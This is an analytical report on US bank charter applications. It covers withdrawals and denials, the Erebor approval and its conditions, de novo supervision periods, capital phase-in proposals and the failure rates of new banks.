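Agencies encourage withdrawals partly to spare applicants embarrassment. On the day the OCC announced its decision on Wise, the company's US-listed shares fell by about 6%, and its London shares fell by as much as 11% during trading. A firm that withdraws avoids such publicity and can try again. But according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog post, the agencies usually explain the problem only in general terms, so the applicant may not know what to fix. Some applicants infer from a long silence that they should withdraw.

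Alt (2024), in *Chasing Charters*, also warns readers not to be misled by the zeros in official statistics. The OCC received 723 applications of all kinds in fiscal 2023, including nine for new charters, and its table shows no denials. Her article and the blog post are not independent evidence, since Alt helped write both and runs a consultancy for applicants. Another of the post's writers, Matthew Bornfreund, later represented bunq. But the Congressional Research Service's *De Novo Banks* also notes that organizers often withdraw problematic applications or never file them, and the experts Seay quotes describe the same practice.

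bunq went through both procedures. It withdrew an earlier application in January 2024, after 301 days, and no public letter explained what was wrong. Its second attempt produced six pages of reasons. Withdrawal figures can also exaggerate the number of failed firms, because one firm may appear several times. S&P Global reports that PayServices, a would-be bank in Florida, withdrew its insurance application three times after hearing from the FDIC.

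The public learns even less about returned applications. On July 17, 2026, four days before it signed the Wise denial, the OCC returned an application from the cryptocurrency firm Zerohash without deciding it. Lucy (2026) reported the return four weeks later in *Zerohash charter application returned in first for OCC*. The firm had applied again by September 1, according to Lucy's *Zerohash refiles its trust bank charter application to OCC* (2026). Without a published letter, outsiders cannot check whether Zerohash's application was less complete than bunq's, which the OCC also faulted for missing explanations.

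The *New Bank Application Numbers Knowledge Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require the OCC to publish yearly totals of denied, withdrawn and returned charter applications, among other outcomes. These totals would show how many applications fail, but not the reasons. The OCC now plans to publish every denial, which would help explain why applications fail. But publication also gives applicants who fear a denial more cause to withdraw before the decision, so the policy could leave fewer denials to learn from.

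Agencies also have some control over how long an application appears to take. In the year to April 2026, the FDIC took an average of 309 days to process an insurance application from the day it arrived, but 136 days from the day it considered the file substantially complete. Its 120-day goal runs from the later date, and it met that goal for ten of its 14 approvals.

### Does precedent limit the regulators?

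An agency with broad tests might still be predictable if it treated like cases alike. In *Skinny Charters*, the law professor Zaring (2025) argues that this is roughly what happens. Scholars usually see licensing as a way either to protect the public or to shield existing firms from competition. Zaring adds that it comes to resemble common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. Officials approve a new application if it is similar enough to ones they have already approved. He finds this ironic because licensing was supposed to require permission in advance, replacing a pure common law system in which people may act first and answer for any harm later.

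To test the idea, Zaring used plagiarism software to find matching phrases of at least five words in the OCC's approval letters for ten national banks and ten national trust banks. Most of the letters were from 2018 to 2021. The median overlap was 25% for letters as a whole, but in the trust banks' letters it was 57% in the sections that set conditions and 78% in the conclusions. Letters for newly formed national banks shared more language with each other than letters for banks converting from another charter did.

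This is good evidence that the OCC reuses its conditions, but weaker evidence that it follows precedent in deciding who gets a charter. The conclusions mostly contain standard legal warnings, such as that the approval is not a contract and that the OCC may rescind it. Any agency would copy such text from one letter to the next, however it had reached its decisions. Zaring writes that the boilerplate hides any differences between the applications. He also had only approvals to compare, so he could not see what distinguished them from similar applications that failed.

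The 2026 denials offer some guidance, but the OCC does not treat its past decisions as precedent the way a court would. In the Wise and bunq letters, it cited its regulations, the banking statutes and its June bulletin, but no earlier charter decision. It also did not explain how either applicant differed from the fintechs it had approved that year. The two letters use almost identical language for the legal tests, but the findings are specific to each firm.

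Changes of leadership have also mattered more than strict precedent would allow. In January 2021 the OCC took a broad view of what national trust banks could do, and several cryptocurrency firms soon won conditional approval. That November it emphasized its discretion to decide which activities counted as trust business. Protego, one of the approved firms, spent $80 million pursuing its charter. Zaring quotes a New York Magazine report that the OCC turned Protego down in 2023 on a technicality the agency had never mentioned, when the firm believed it had met every requirement.

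The OCC's approvals could rise without a change to the main tests in the regulation. In 2024 the OCC received one application for a new bank and approved none. It received 22 in the first seven months of 2026 and approved 14. Michael Hsu, who led the agency in 2024, said that it would not lower its standards to attract fintechs. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller since July 2025, has rejected "blanket barriers" to banks that deal in digital assets. The written tests allow both Hsu's caution and Gould's more welcoming approach. Applicants plan with this discretion in mind. PYMNTS's *OCC Charter Backlog Could Leave Late FinTech Applicants Behind* (2026) warns that the backlog, limited staff and the 2028 election cycle could make the next approvals harder to get.

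### Erebor and the charge of political favor

Broad discretion also makes accusations of favoritism hard to answer. Erebor, a bank for technology companies, their employees and their investors, applied for a national charter on June 11, 2025. The OCC (2025) gave it preliminary conditional approval on October 15, the first for a new bank under Gould. The FDIC approved its insurance in December, and it opened in February 2026.

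Later that month, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Gould to ask whether political connections had influenced the approval (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Erebor's investors include Palmer Luckey, Joe Lonsdale and Peter Thiel, whom Warren describes as major donors to President Trump and the Republican Party. She cites a Business Insider report on a fundraising memo that told investors to expect approval by the end of 2025. According to the report, the memo promised that Luckey's "political network will get this done" and mentioned a co-founder's "unique connectivity to banking regulators", including Gould.

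Warren also points out that Adam Cohen, the lawyer who submitted Erebor's application, became the OCC's chief counsel less than two months later. She asks for proof that he recused himself. She thinks the business plan is risky and the executives have too little banking experience, and writes that the chief risk officer apparently left before the bank opened.

When the OCC announced the approval, it said it had used "the same rigorous review and standards applied to all charter applications". That statement came four months before Warren wrote, so it does not address her questions. It is also hard to verify, because the public cannot see the confidential parts of the applications or the examiners' assessments.

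The speed of the approval is weak evidence of favoritism. Erebor waited 126 days, close to the OCC's target of 120. The national banks in Zaring's sample waited 189 days on average, but some fintechs on the CLS Blue Sky Blog's list won approval in about 60 days. The memo is more troubling, though founders raising money have a reason to exaggerate their influence. Someone who knew the OCC's target and Gould's views could also have predicted approval by December without inside help.

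Gould's OCC has since approved many other new banks, which suggests a general policy of granting more charters. Such a policy could explain Erebor's approval, but it doesn't rule out special treatment. Warren presents her charge as something for an inquiry to establish. She asks for the OCC's messages with the White House and Erebor, along with records of their meetings, which could show whether anyone intervened.

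Her last question is how many of the banks whose applications the OCC approved in the past five years opened without a chief risk officer, which a simple count could answer. If there were several, Erebor's vacancy would look ordinary. If Erebor was the only one, the OCC would need to explain why it allowed that vacancy, six months before it counted a part-time chief executive against bunq.

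## What do the conditions of approval bind a new bank to do?

Regulators can restrict a new bank after they approve it, as they did with Erebor, the technology bank whose quick approval drew criticism in the Senate. The OCC (2025) set its terms in an eight-page letter on October 15, 2025, and the FDIC added 16 conditions in an order on December 16. Erebor received its charter on February 6, 2026 and opened two days later. The OCC counts it as the first new full-service national bank in five years.

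The application that Cohen (2025) filed for the organizers lists artificial intelligence, defense, manufacturing and virtual currencies as target industries. The bank would take ordinary deposits and handle stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a dollar. The organizers also told investors they planned to make loans for AI chips, according to PYMNTS's *Startup Bank Erebor Eyes Valuation of $8 Billion* (2026). Regulators had few similar banks to compare it with, which may explain why some of the conditions are unusually strict or technical.

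| What Erebor has to do | Imposed by | Risk | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 60 days' notice of a significant change of plan, and wait for written non-objection | OCC (the FDIC has a similar condition) | The bank becomes riskier than the one regulators approved | Until three years after opening |
| Keep a Tier 1 leverage ratio of at least 12% | Both | Losses exceed the owners' money | First three years |
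| Wait for non-objection before appointing directors and senior officers | OCC | An unsuitable person takes an important job | Until three years after opening |
| Start with at least $276 million of capital | FDIC | Early losses use up the capital | At opening |
| Demand more money under a capital-call agreement if capital runs low | FDIC | Nobody rescues the bank in time | No end date given |
| Submit large shareholders for review | Both | An unsuitable person gains control | Before opening |
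| Obtain non-objection to the final design of its computer systems | OCC | The systems fail or expose customers' data | Before opening |
| Show that an independent party has validated its core system | FDIC | Account records are wrong | Before opening |
| Be able to stop all deposit transactions at once | FDIC | Money keeps moving after the bank fails | From the start of insurance |
| Open before the approvals expire | Both | The regulators' findings go out of date | 12 months (FDIC) or 18 months (OCC) |

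### The opening capital and the promise of more

When the OCC gave its preliminary approval, Erebor had almost no capital. The founders were to receive initial shares worth $100 in total, in return for services rather than cash. The organizers said investors would supply the rest of the capital and the bank would soon sign a binding commitment for it. The OCC reserved the right to rescind its approval if the organizers did not do as they had said.

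Two months later, the FDIC required at least $276 million of paid-in capital. Warren (2026) attached what appears to be the fundraising memo that Business Insider described to a later letter to the OCC. The memo mentions about $275 million of cash. If it is genuine, the FDIC was probably requiring roughly the amount the organizers had already planned to raise. Banking Dive reports that Erebor opened with $635 million, more than twice the minimum.

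The 12% leverage ratio is one and a half times the 8% that regulators normally want from a new bank. The OCC did not explain the higher figure in its letter, but it generally asks for more capital behind an unproven business. The organizers expected to keep at least 12%. That is not far above what established banks hold. The median among US banks with $1 billion to $10 billion of assets was 10.45% in mid-2026, according to EconoMonitor's *Erebor Bank* (2026).

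A new bank often has a parent company that can add money if something goes wrong. Erebor does not, because its parent, Erebor Group, was to merge into the bank before opening. The capital-call agreement partly makes up for this by giving Erebor the right to demand more capital. The FDIC's order requires the bank to use that right within three business days of falling below its minimum ratio, which leaves managers little time to wait for the ratio to recover. They also cannot change or cancel the agreement unless the OCC states in writing that it does not object.

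Suppose a bank with $276 million of capital and $2.3 billion of average assets, a ratio of 12%, loses $100 million. That leaves $176 million of capital and $2.2 billion of assets, a ratio of 8%. Under the simplified capital rules that Erebor chose, a bank needed 9% to count as "well capitalized" when the OCC wrote its letter. Reaching 9% would take about $24 million, which the agreement would require the bank to call for. Getting back to 12% would take another $76 million, which the bank would have to find in other ways. The FDIC's order also limits how much Erebor must call for, but the public copy leaves out the figure, so outsiders can't tell how large a loss the agreement would cover.

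### The people in charge

The OCC accepted 11 named people as organizers, directors or officers. Until Erebor has been open for three years, it needs a letter of no objection from the OCC to appoint a new director or senior officer. This requirement specifically covers the chief information security officer and the officer responsible for money-laundering controls. A fast-growing bank might be tempted to fill these jobs cheaply, because they bring in no revenue. The OCC did not commit to answering within 90 days, so Erebor can't treat a long silence as permission.

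One of the 11, the chief risk officer (CRO), had left by the time Erebor opened, and a temporary replacement was in place. Gould told Warren that OCC staff were "satisfied by the appointment of a well-qualified interim CRO". The OCC's power to review appointments let its staff consider the replacement and delay the opening if they thought that person unsuitable, but it did not guarantee that Erebor would open with a permanent risk officer.

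Owners can matter as much as managers, because a large shareholder might get friendly directors elected or press the bank to lend to the shareholder's own companies. Anyone who wanted 10% or more of Erebor's initial shares needed the OCC's non-objection before buying. Until the bank opened, the FDIC also had to approve any change in these large holdings. Since then, the Change in Bank Control Act, a general law, has applied instead.

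The FDIC also required Erebor to tell all its proposed directors about any planned transactions in which insiders had an interest, including who was involved and how much the transactions would cost. Directors who don't know that a colleague owns the company on the other side of a contract are unlikely to ask whether the price is fair. Erebor also had to submit its final pay agreements with directors and senior officers, and to act if the FDIC objected to them. If a background check was still unfinished, the FDIC could require action later if the check found a problem.

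### Computer systems and the emergency stop

Erebor planned to use its own core processing system, the software that records each customer's balance and updates it after every payment. A serious error in it could affect every account at the bank. Before opening, Erebor had to send the OCC a complete description of its systems, including a diagram, a risk assessment and a risk management plan. OCC staff then had to state in writing that they had no objection. The software was apparently unfinished when the OCC gave its preliminary approval, because the letter calls for Erebor to develop it fully "within the stated timelines".

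The FDIC also wanted evidence that an independent party had validated the core system, and Erebor had to fix any deficiencies to the FDIC's satisfaction. Independent validation is a stronger test than reviewing a description of the system, since a well-designed system can still have faults in its code. The regulators also did not need enough programmers of their own to check the whole system.

Regulators wrote most of the conditions to keep Erebor from failing, but one was meant to make a failure easier to manage. It required Erebor to build a way to immediately stop accepting, creating and carrying out transactions. The FDIC linked this to its rules for processing deposit accounts when a bank fails. To work out how much each depositor is owed, the FDIC has to determine every balance as of a single moment, which is hard if money is still moving. This matters more at Erebor than at a bank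 that processes most payments on weekdays, because stablecoin payments can go through at any hour. Erebor opened on a Sunday partly to draw attention to that.

Dolsenhe and Small, in *De novo national banks face a new road map to OCC approval*, argue that the OCC's handling of Erebor marks a shift towards examining more of a bank's operations after preliminary approval. Organizers used to see that approval as a near guarantee of opening if they could raise the money, because the OCC had already studied their operations closely. Dolsenhe and Small warn that the OCC may not accept a bank's systems before the approval expires, and that investors may therefore give the approval less weight.

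Their warning is reasonable, though the change may be smaller than they suggest. Under the OCC's *Preopening Examination Notification*, an undated template letter, examiners are already supposed to compare a bank with its business plan shortly before opening and report any major deviation that could delay the opening or cause the bank to lose its approval. Erebor got through the organization phase in less than four months.

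The OCC gave Erebor until October 15, 2026 to raise its capital and until April 15, 2027 to open. The FDIC's approval would have expired on December 16, 2026. Since Erebor needed both approvals, the FDIC's date was the practical deadline for opening, unless the agency granted an extension. These deadlines matter because regulators approve particular managers, investors and forecasts, all of which can change in a year or two.

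### Why Erebor has to obey

Before Erebor opened, regulators could enforce their conditions by refusing to let it open. The OCC could modify, suspend or rescind its preliminary approval if it thought events justified it. The FDIC kept a similar power until Erebor's deposit insurance took effect. It made sense to check the computer systems before opening, because if the core system had failed its validation, Erebor would have had to wait, but no customer would have lost access to an account.

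Stopping a bank that is already open is harder, because people depend on it for their wages and bills. The OCC therefore stated that its conditions on the plan, the leverage ratio and new managers were "imposed in writing", a phrase from 12 USC 1818, the main federal law on enforcement against banks. Under that law, breaking such a condition is by itself grounds for a cease-and-desist order, which can require the bank to stop what it is doing and correct the problem. Regulators can also impose fines. In serious cases, they can remove the people responsible, and the FDIC can begin proceedings to end the bank's deposit insurance.

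Written conditions are most useful when the regulator and the bank disagree about how dangerous something is. Most banks with a leverage ratio of 11% would be well above the legal minimum, so a regulator who wanted more capital would have to argue that the bank's business was unusually risky. If Erebor's ratio fell to 11%, the OCC would only have to show that it was below the 12% required by the bank's conditions of approval, without proving that the bank was unsafe.

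The business plan condition is harder to enforce this way, because the OCC and the bank could disagree about whether a change was significant. The leverage ratio is less open to dispute, but it restricts a bank's growth less than it might seem to.

### How far $276 million goes

Dividing Erebor's minimum opening capital by its required leverage ratio gives the most assets that this capital could support:

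$276 million ÷ 0.12 = $2.3 billion

At the usual 8%, the same capital would support $3.45 billion of assets, so the higher ratio reduces the bank's maximum size by a third unless it raises more capital. At 12%, every $1 million the bank loses lowers that maximum by about another $8.3 million.

Erebor passed $2.3 billion within its first five months. Every insured bank files a quarterly call report, which sets out its assets, liabilities and income. The figures below come from Erebor's reports, as republished in Visbanking's *Erebor Bank Na* (2026) for March, by EconoMonitor for June, and in Visbanking's *Erebor Bank, N.A* for September:

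| 2026 | Assets | Deposits | Loans | Equity | Equity as a share of assets | Assets this equity would support at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 | $1.70 billion | $1.10 billion | None | $0.60 billion | 35% | $5.0 billion |
| June 30 | $4.7 billion | $4.1 billion | $77 million | $0.60 billion | 13% | $5.0 billion |
| September 30 | $8.67 billion | $7.11 billion | $443 million | $1.53 billion | 18% | $12.8 billion |

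The last column is slightly too high, because regulators subtract goodwill and some other items from equity when they calculate Tier 1 capital. Even so, it shows how close Erebor came to its limit in the summer. At the end of June, Erebor had room for only about $300 million more in assets. Its deposits had grown by an average of $33 million a day since March, and at that rate it would have reached the limit in nine or ten days.

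Deposits reached $4.6 billion at the end of July, according to PYMNTS. With about $600 million of capital, Erebor would have had roughly $5.2 billion of assets, slightly more than its capital could support at a 12% leverage ratio. It could still have met the condition, because the ratio uses average assets over the quarter, which lag behind the latest total at a growing bank.

Erebor's reported ratio for June shows how misleading an average can be. The ratio was 38.81%, about three times the bank's equity as a share of its assets on the last day of the quarter, so anyone who looked only at the ratio would have thought the bank had plenty of room to grow. If assets had risen steadily from $1.7 billion to $4.7 billion over the quarter, they would have averaged $3.2 billion and the ratio would have been about 19%. A ratio of 38.81% implies average assets of only about $1.5 billion, less than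 Erebor held at either the start or the end of the quarter. Its balances may have dipped in between, or the calculation may be wrong.

Erebor raised $1.5 billion that summer at a valuation of $8 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Stenlund's *Entreprenörens nischbank går som tåget* (2026). Its equity rose by more than $900 million between June and September, despite a third-quarter loss of $10.6 million. It could then grow to about $12.8 billion of assets and keep a ratio of 12%. By December 3, the bank had $10 billion of assets and had raised $2.2 billion in total, its chief executive, Owen Rapaport, said in Globes' *Erebor Bank CEO* (2026).

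To raise new capital, a bank's existing owners have to give up part of the bank. Under a 12% requirement, the bank needs another $120 million for each extra $1 billion of assets. To raise that amount, the owners give up only about 1.5% of the bank if investors value it at $8 billion, but almost 11% if investors value it at $1 billion. The same requirement therefore limits a bank much less when investors value it highly. PYMNTS reported high demand for Erebor's shares, so the 12% requirement probably did little to slow its growth.

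A capital ratio may thus restrain growth least when investors are most optimistic, which is also when they may be overlooking risks. But the ratio also protects depositors, and Erebor's depositors were much better protected in September than its growth rate alone would suggest. The bank held $7.29 billion in cash, and its equity was more than three times the value of all its loans. The owners' money would have covered the loan losses even if every borrower had defaulted and the bank had recovered nothing.

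### The limit on changing the plan

The leverage ratio treats cash and loans alike, so Erebor could lend out most of its $7.29 billion of cash without changing the ratio, though it would become a far riskier bank. The condition on changes of plan covers this danger, because the OCC counts a change to Erebor's risk and operating limits as a significant deviation. Some of those limits are intended to ensure that the bank holds plenty of cash and assets it can sell quickly.

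If Erebor wants to change such a limit, it has to tell the OCC at least 60 days in advance and wait for a written statement of no objection. The OCC can refuse, or it can agree with new conditions, such as allowing more lending only if Erebor holds more capital. The FDIC also requires notice of major changes during the first three years, but leaves the decision to the OCC as the bank's main regulator.

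The public cannot see most of the limits. Erebor put its business plan and financial projections in a confidential part of the application, arguing that competitors could exploit them. One projection in the OCC's letter is that Erebor expected to hold an average of $1 million in virtual currencies to pay transaction fees during its first three years. It would presumably have to ask the OCC before holding $100 million for that purpose.

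The apparent fundraising memo caps loans at 50% of deposits. If the confidential plan has the same limit, Erebor could have lent about $3.6 billion in September, eight times what it had actually lent. Loans rose from about 2% of deposits in June to 6% in September, and managers put the figure at about 12% in November, according to Stenlund. An increase like this can change the bank's risks considerably without breaking any limit the regulators approved.

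It is less clear whether growing faster than planned would itself count as a significant deviation. Neither agency gave a percentage or dollar amount in its general condition on the plan. The capital requirement is a rough clue to what they expected, because regulators normally judge a new bank's capital against the assets it should have in its third year. If they did so here, the $276 million minimum would suggest a plan for no more than $2.3 billion of assets. Erebor had nearly four times that after less than eight months. But the organizers may have planned to raise more capital as the bank grew, which would make the opening minimum a poor guide to its expected size.

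A bank can also miss its plan without deciding to change it. Demand for Erebor's cryptocurrency-backed loans has been lower than the bank expected, according to *Palmer Luckey's Erebor bank eyes $8bn valuation* (Dina, 2026). The memo forecast a profit by the sixth month of operation, but the bank was still losing money in the third quarter. Missing a forecast is different from starting a new line of business, although examiners would want to know why it happened. A bank that earns less than it expected may also be tempted to make riskier loans.

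Expansion abroad is another difficult case. The Information's *Luckey's Erebor Bank Plots Syria Expansion* describes Erebor as an important new financial link between the United States and Venezuela, and reports that the bank has told staff and some investors it could help Syria too. Work in either country could bring serious sanctions and money-laundering risks. But Erebor's public application mentioned international companies and foreign banks as customers, so the bank could argue that such work was always part of its plan. Whether the OCC would agree may depend on the confidential details.

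The 60-day notice period suits decisions that managers can postpone, such as launching a product or entering a country. It is harder to apply to deposits, which can arrive faster than expected. At $33 million a day, Erebor would take in about $2 billion in 60 days. The bank could slow deposits by turning away new customers or paying less interest, but it would have to start before the OCC had finished its review.

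The public doesn't know whether the OCC has used this condition to restrain Erebor. The bank may have submitted a revised plan and received a non-objection, or the OCC may have decided that the bank's growth did not require one. The OCC might also have blocked a proposal that Erebor never announced.

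## How are young banks supervised, and why has the period changed?

Most new banks face milder versions of Erebor's conditions, normally for three years. The three federal banking agencies each set their own rules for this *de novo* period, and they have not always agreed on how long it should last.

### The first three years

The clearest timetable is in the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of De Novo State Member Banks* (SR 20-16, 2020), a letter to its regional Reserve Banks. It covers state banks that join the Federal Reserve System, and it was still on the agency's website in March 2026. Examiners make a first, targeted visit within six months of a bank's opening. They may concentrate on the managers and on how the bank controls its risks, which makes sense because few loans are old enough by then to have gone bad. They also compare the bank's results with its forecasts.

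Within 12 months, examiners carry out a full examination and give the bank a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5. The rating covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Full examinations continue every 12 months until the bank has had three and has been open for three years. The Federal Reserve may then move it to the normal schedule, which allows small, healthy banks 18 months between examinations.

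Like the FDIC and the OCC, the Federal Reserve typically requires new banks to keep a Tier 1 leverage ratio of at least 8% for their first three years. If a bank falls below that, the regional Reserve Bank has to consult the Board's staff. Examiners also look closely at any bank that stays above 8% only because its owners keep adding money.

Regulators also limit dividends, because dividends reduce capital. The Federal Reserve generally expects a new bank to earn a rating of 1 or 2 in two full examinations in a row before it pays any, which takes about two years. The FDIC's *Applications for Deposit Insurance* (1997) proposed a policy, issued the next year, that allows a new bank to pay cash dividends only from net operating profits, and only if it has set aside enough for bad loans and has adequate capital.

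The FDIC's previous rule was stricter, because a bank had to earn back all its early losses before it could pay a dividend. If a bank lost $4 million in its first two years and earned $1 million in its third, it had to earn another $3 million before paying one. Under the newer rule, it could pay out some of the $1 million straight away.

The 1997 policy also called for an annual audit by an independent accountant for three years. The FDIC had previously asked for five, and shortened the requirement to match the other federal regulators. The Federal Reserve now asks small new banks only to consider an audit. (A separate law requires audits at larger banks.)

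The agencies differ more over changes to a bank's business plan. The OCC told Erebor to give 60 days' notice and wait for written non-objection. The FDIC generally requires new banks to get its approval before any material change. It normally counts a change as material if it would increase total assets, total revenue or a single type of loan or deposit by 25% or more (FDIC, 2016). A bank that planned to make $8 million of construction loans would therefore need approval to make $10 million, even if its total lending was on target. Entering a new market or buying another business can also count as a material change.

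Under the Federal Reserve's looser rule, a member bank of any age needs the Board's permission to change the general character of its business.

The standard period was still three years in late 2025, when both the OCC and the FDIC applied it to Erebor. The 2026 ROAD to Housing Act lets regulators ease the capital rules for some new banks, but its banking provisions do not take effect until January 7, 2027, according to Haas, Aguggia and colleagues in *Congress Passes 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026).

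### From three years to seven

The three-year period reflects a rough judgment about how long a new bank takes to become stable. In 1997 the FDIC wrote that, in its experience, a new bank could reasonably be expected to have carried out its plan and reached stable operations within three years. The FDIC was explaining a rule about managers' stock options, but the same reasoning fits the three-year period as a whole.

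The financial crisis cast doubt on whether the period of extra supervision was long enough. On August 28, 2009, the FDIC (2009) extended it to seven years for the banks it supervised. Banks less than seven years old were over-represented among the failures of 2008 and 2009, and many had failed between their fourth and seventh years, after the extra supervision had ended. More than a quarter of the 81 banks that had failed so far in 2009 had opened after 2000, according to American Banker's *New-Bank Probation Extended, Intensified*. The FDIC also found that a number of young banks had changed their plans in ways that added risk, without the controls to manage it.

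Under the new policy, banks faced annual examinations and the 8% capital requirement for seven years. Before the end of the third year, they had to submit a new plan for years four to seven. They also needed the FDIC's approval for material changes to their plans, whereas previously they only had to notify the agency. A bank that made such a change without approval could be fined.

The FDIC applied the longer examination schedule even to banks that had already finished their three years. Bank of Cape Cod, in Massachusetts, had finished its three years 12 days before the announcement. Its chief executive, Timothy Telman, told American Banker that the FDIC should have distinguished between safer and riskier banks. Dawn Griffin, who ran a young bank in Georgia, was less worried and thought many of the troubled banks had strayed from their original plans, probably to increase their income.

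The timing of the failures is weaker evidence for a longer period of supervision than it seems. A bank that opened in mid-2003 was in its fifth or sixth year during 2008, so the crisis would have caught many young banks at that age whatever the rules were. Loans also take time to go bad, and the FDIC noted that problems at some young banks were hidden while their loans were new. Young banks were not in much worse condition than community banks overall. In August 2009, about 13% of banks in their first seven years had one of the two worst ratings, compared with 11% of all community banks (Eberley and Pearce, 2016, *Rescission of Memorandum entitled Deposit Insurance Application Processing*).

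Young banks' changes to their business plans were a better reason to act, because requiring approval addresses them directly. But the FDIC also found that some troubled or failed young banks had broken conditions they were already under. Those banks needed stricter enforcement more than extra years of probation.

The seven-year period applied only to state banks outside the Federal Reserve System, and the FDIC generally exempted banks with an established parent company in good standing. The Federal Reserve already used a five-year period, according to American Banker, so two similar banks could be on probation for different lengths of time. In June 2020, SR 20-16 replaced a 1991 letter and set the Federal Reserve's period at three years.

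### From seven back to three

The FDIC ended the seven-year period on April 6, 2016 (FDIC, 2016). Eberley and Pearce, the two FDIC officials who recommended the change, told the agency's board that supervision had improved. Since 2009, the FDIC had tightened its rules on capital, liquidity and risky funding for all banks, and its examiners had better procedures for assessing new ones. The industry had also recovered, with the FDIC's list of problem banks shrinking from 884 at the end of 2010 to 203 in September 2015.

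Very few banks had opened since 2011, and FDIC chairman Martin Gruenberg also presented the shorter period as a way to help more open, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Announces Effort to Encourage De Novo Applications* (2016). He argued that new banks lend in places that larger banks may overlook.

The shortage of new banks also made it hard to tell whether the improved supervision worked, because there were hardly any to test the new procedures on. The shorter list of problem banks reflected the recovery of the whole industry. Returning the period to three years did not restore the old pace of bank openings. New banks have averaged only about six a year since 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 6955* (2026).

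When the FDIC restored the three-year period, it kept one part of the 2009 policy. Rather than go back to asking only for notice, it wrote that day that its orders generally required new banks to get approval for material changes to their plans during those three years.

### What ends after three years

| Rule | First three years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full examinations | Every 12 months | Every 12 months, or every 18 for small banks in good condition |
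| Tier 1 leverage ratio | At least 8% | At least 4% to avoid counting as undercapitalized |
| Dividends | Special limits for new banks | The limits that apply to all banks |
| Independent audits | Required by the FDIC, encouraged by the Federal Reserve | Required by law only at larger banks |
| Changes of plan | Approval or non-objection for major changes | Federal Reserve members still need permission to change the general character of their business |

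The special conditions on capital and plans normally end on a fixed date, without a final test. The Federal Reserve may relax the examination schedule after three years but does not have to. Higher insurance premiums can last longer. When the FDIC wrote its 2009 letter, new banks generally paid them for their first five years.

Regulators can keep restrictions on a bank, though they usually need a reason specific to that bank. A bank with poor ratings does not qualify for 18-month gaps between examinations. The OCC's 8% requirement may last longer than three years if the agency does not yet expect the bank to stay profitable. Regulators can also set a higher capital requirement for a single bank of any age, or issue an enforcement order if they find unsafe practices. Once the original conditions have lapsed, they have to justify these steps with the bank's current problems.

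New banks with strong parents can get easier terms from the start. The Federal Reserve may examine a new bank less often if its parent is sound and has more than $3 billion of assets. The FDIC's 1997 policy also let a strong parent put in less money at first. The parent had to provide enough for an 8% capital ratio at the end of the first year, instead of the third, and promise in writing to keep the ratio there for three years.

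### Proposals to phase in capital

The ROAD to Housing Act would extend a form of this leniency to banks without strong parents. It authorizes a pilot program that gives some new banks two years to meet the full capital standards. To qualify, a bank must open between 2026 and 2028 and have less than $10 billion of assets. Banks in the program may also deviate from their business plans during the two years if regulators approve. Most of the act's provisions on community banks require regulators to act by July 11, 2027, according to NAHB's *ROAD to Housing’s Community Bank Provisions Broaden Builder Financing Options* (2026).

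NAHB represents home builders, who support the program because small builders often borrow from community banks. The Congressional Research Service notes that new banks currently must meet all their capital requirements on opening day, and that some people partly blame the cost of regulation for the shortage of new banks. With a phase-in, organizers could open with less money and raise the rest once they had customers.

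The main argument against letting new banks start with less capital is that they usually lose money at first, which is when they most need capital. Suppose regulators let a bank with $100 million of assets start with a ratio of 5% instead of 8%. If it then lost $3 million, it would have $2 million of capital left instead of $5 million, and its ratio would be about 2%. The FDIC accepted less initial capital from banks with strong parent companies because it could judge whether the parent was able to add more later. An independent bank would have to find new investors soon after reporting losses.

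The program's effect also depends on which capital standards regulators phase in. If they relaxed only the general minimum, new banks would gain almost nothing, because the customary 8% is well above it. New banks would also gain little if examiners kept judging a bank's opening capital against the assets it expects to have in its third year, since the phase-in lasts only two years.

Some members of Congress want to go further. A January 2025 bill would have given new banks three years to meet capital requirements and regulators 30 days to answer a request to change a business plan (The Lobby News, *Promoting New Bank Formation Act*). In January 2026, House Republicans put a three-year phase-in into a larger bill, H.R. 6955 (ABA Banking Journal, *House Republicans propose bill to overhaul community bank regulation*, 2026). In a letter backing it, banking associations argued that current rules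 too often ignore the size and risks of community banks (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

After the housing act passed, the House replaced the three-year phase-in with a plan to make the new two-year program permanent. The House Rules Committee's *Text of H.R. 6955, the Main Street Capital Access Act* (2026) would also halve a 180-day limit in the housing act, apparently the time regulators have to answer requests to change a plan. The House passed the bill 270 to 155 on July 21, according to Ripon Advance's *House advances Barr and Hill’s Main Street Capital Access Act to Senate* (2026). It needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Williams reported in *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate* (2026). If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

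The bill would let regulators end the program only if they jointly found, in the first half of 2031, that it had significantly harmed the safety of the banks it covered. That might be too early to judge. A bank that opened at the end of 2028 would be in its third year by then, and many of the young banks that failed in 2008 and 2009 were older than that.

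## Do screening and probation prevent failures, and what do they cost?

New banks fail more often than small established ones, even though regulators examine them before they open. *The Entry, Performance, and Risk Profile of De Novo Banks* (Lee and Yom, 2016) followed the 1,042 community banks that opened in the United States from 2000 to 2008. By September 2014, 12.8% of them had failed, compared with 4.9% of small established banks. Most of the failures came after the housing market collapsed.

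Banks that opened in the early 1980s did worse than small, established banks. DeYoung (2000), in *For How Long Are Newly Chartered Banks Financially Fragile?*, tracked 1,664 of the new banks for about 14 years, through a wave of bank failures that peaked in 1988 and 1989. The paper compared them with 2,047 banks in the same local markets that were at least 20 years old and had less than $100 million of assets.

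| Outcome | Opened 1980–85 | Established banks, same years | Opened 2000–08 | Established banks, same years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 23% | 8% | 13% | 5% |
| Left without failing | 46% | 39% | 20% | 25% |
| Still operating | 31% | 52% | 68% | 70% |

Nearly all the banks that left without failing sold themselves to other banks. Few of these sales look like disguised failures. In the later group, about 60% of the banks that sold had received one of the two best ratings at their last examination.

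### Why the danger comes after the third year

A new bank is safest when it has just opened. It has raised its capital but made few loans, so its capital is large compared with its assets, and the loans are too new to have gone bad. In Lee and Yom's sample, the typical ratio of capital to assets at the start was between 48% and 77%, depending on the year the banks opened.

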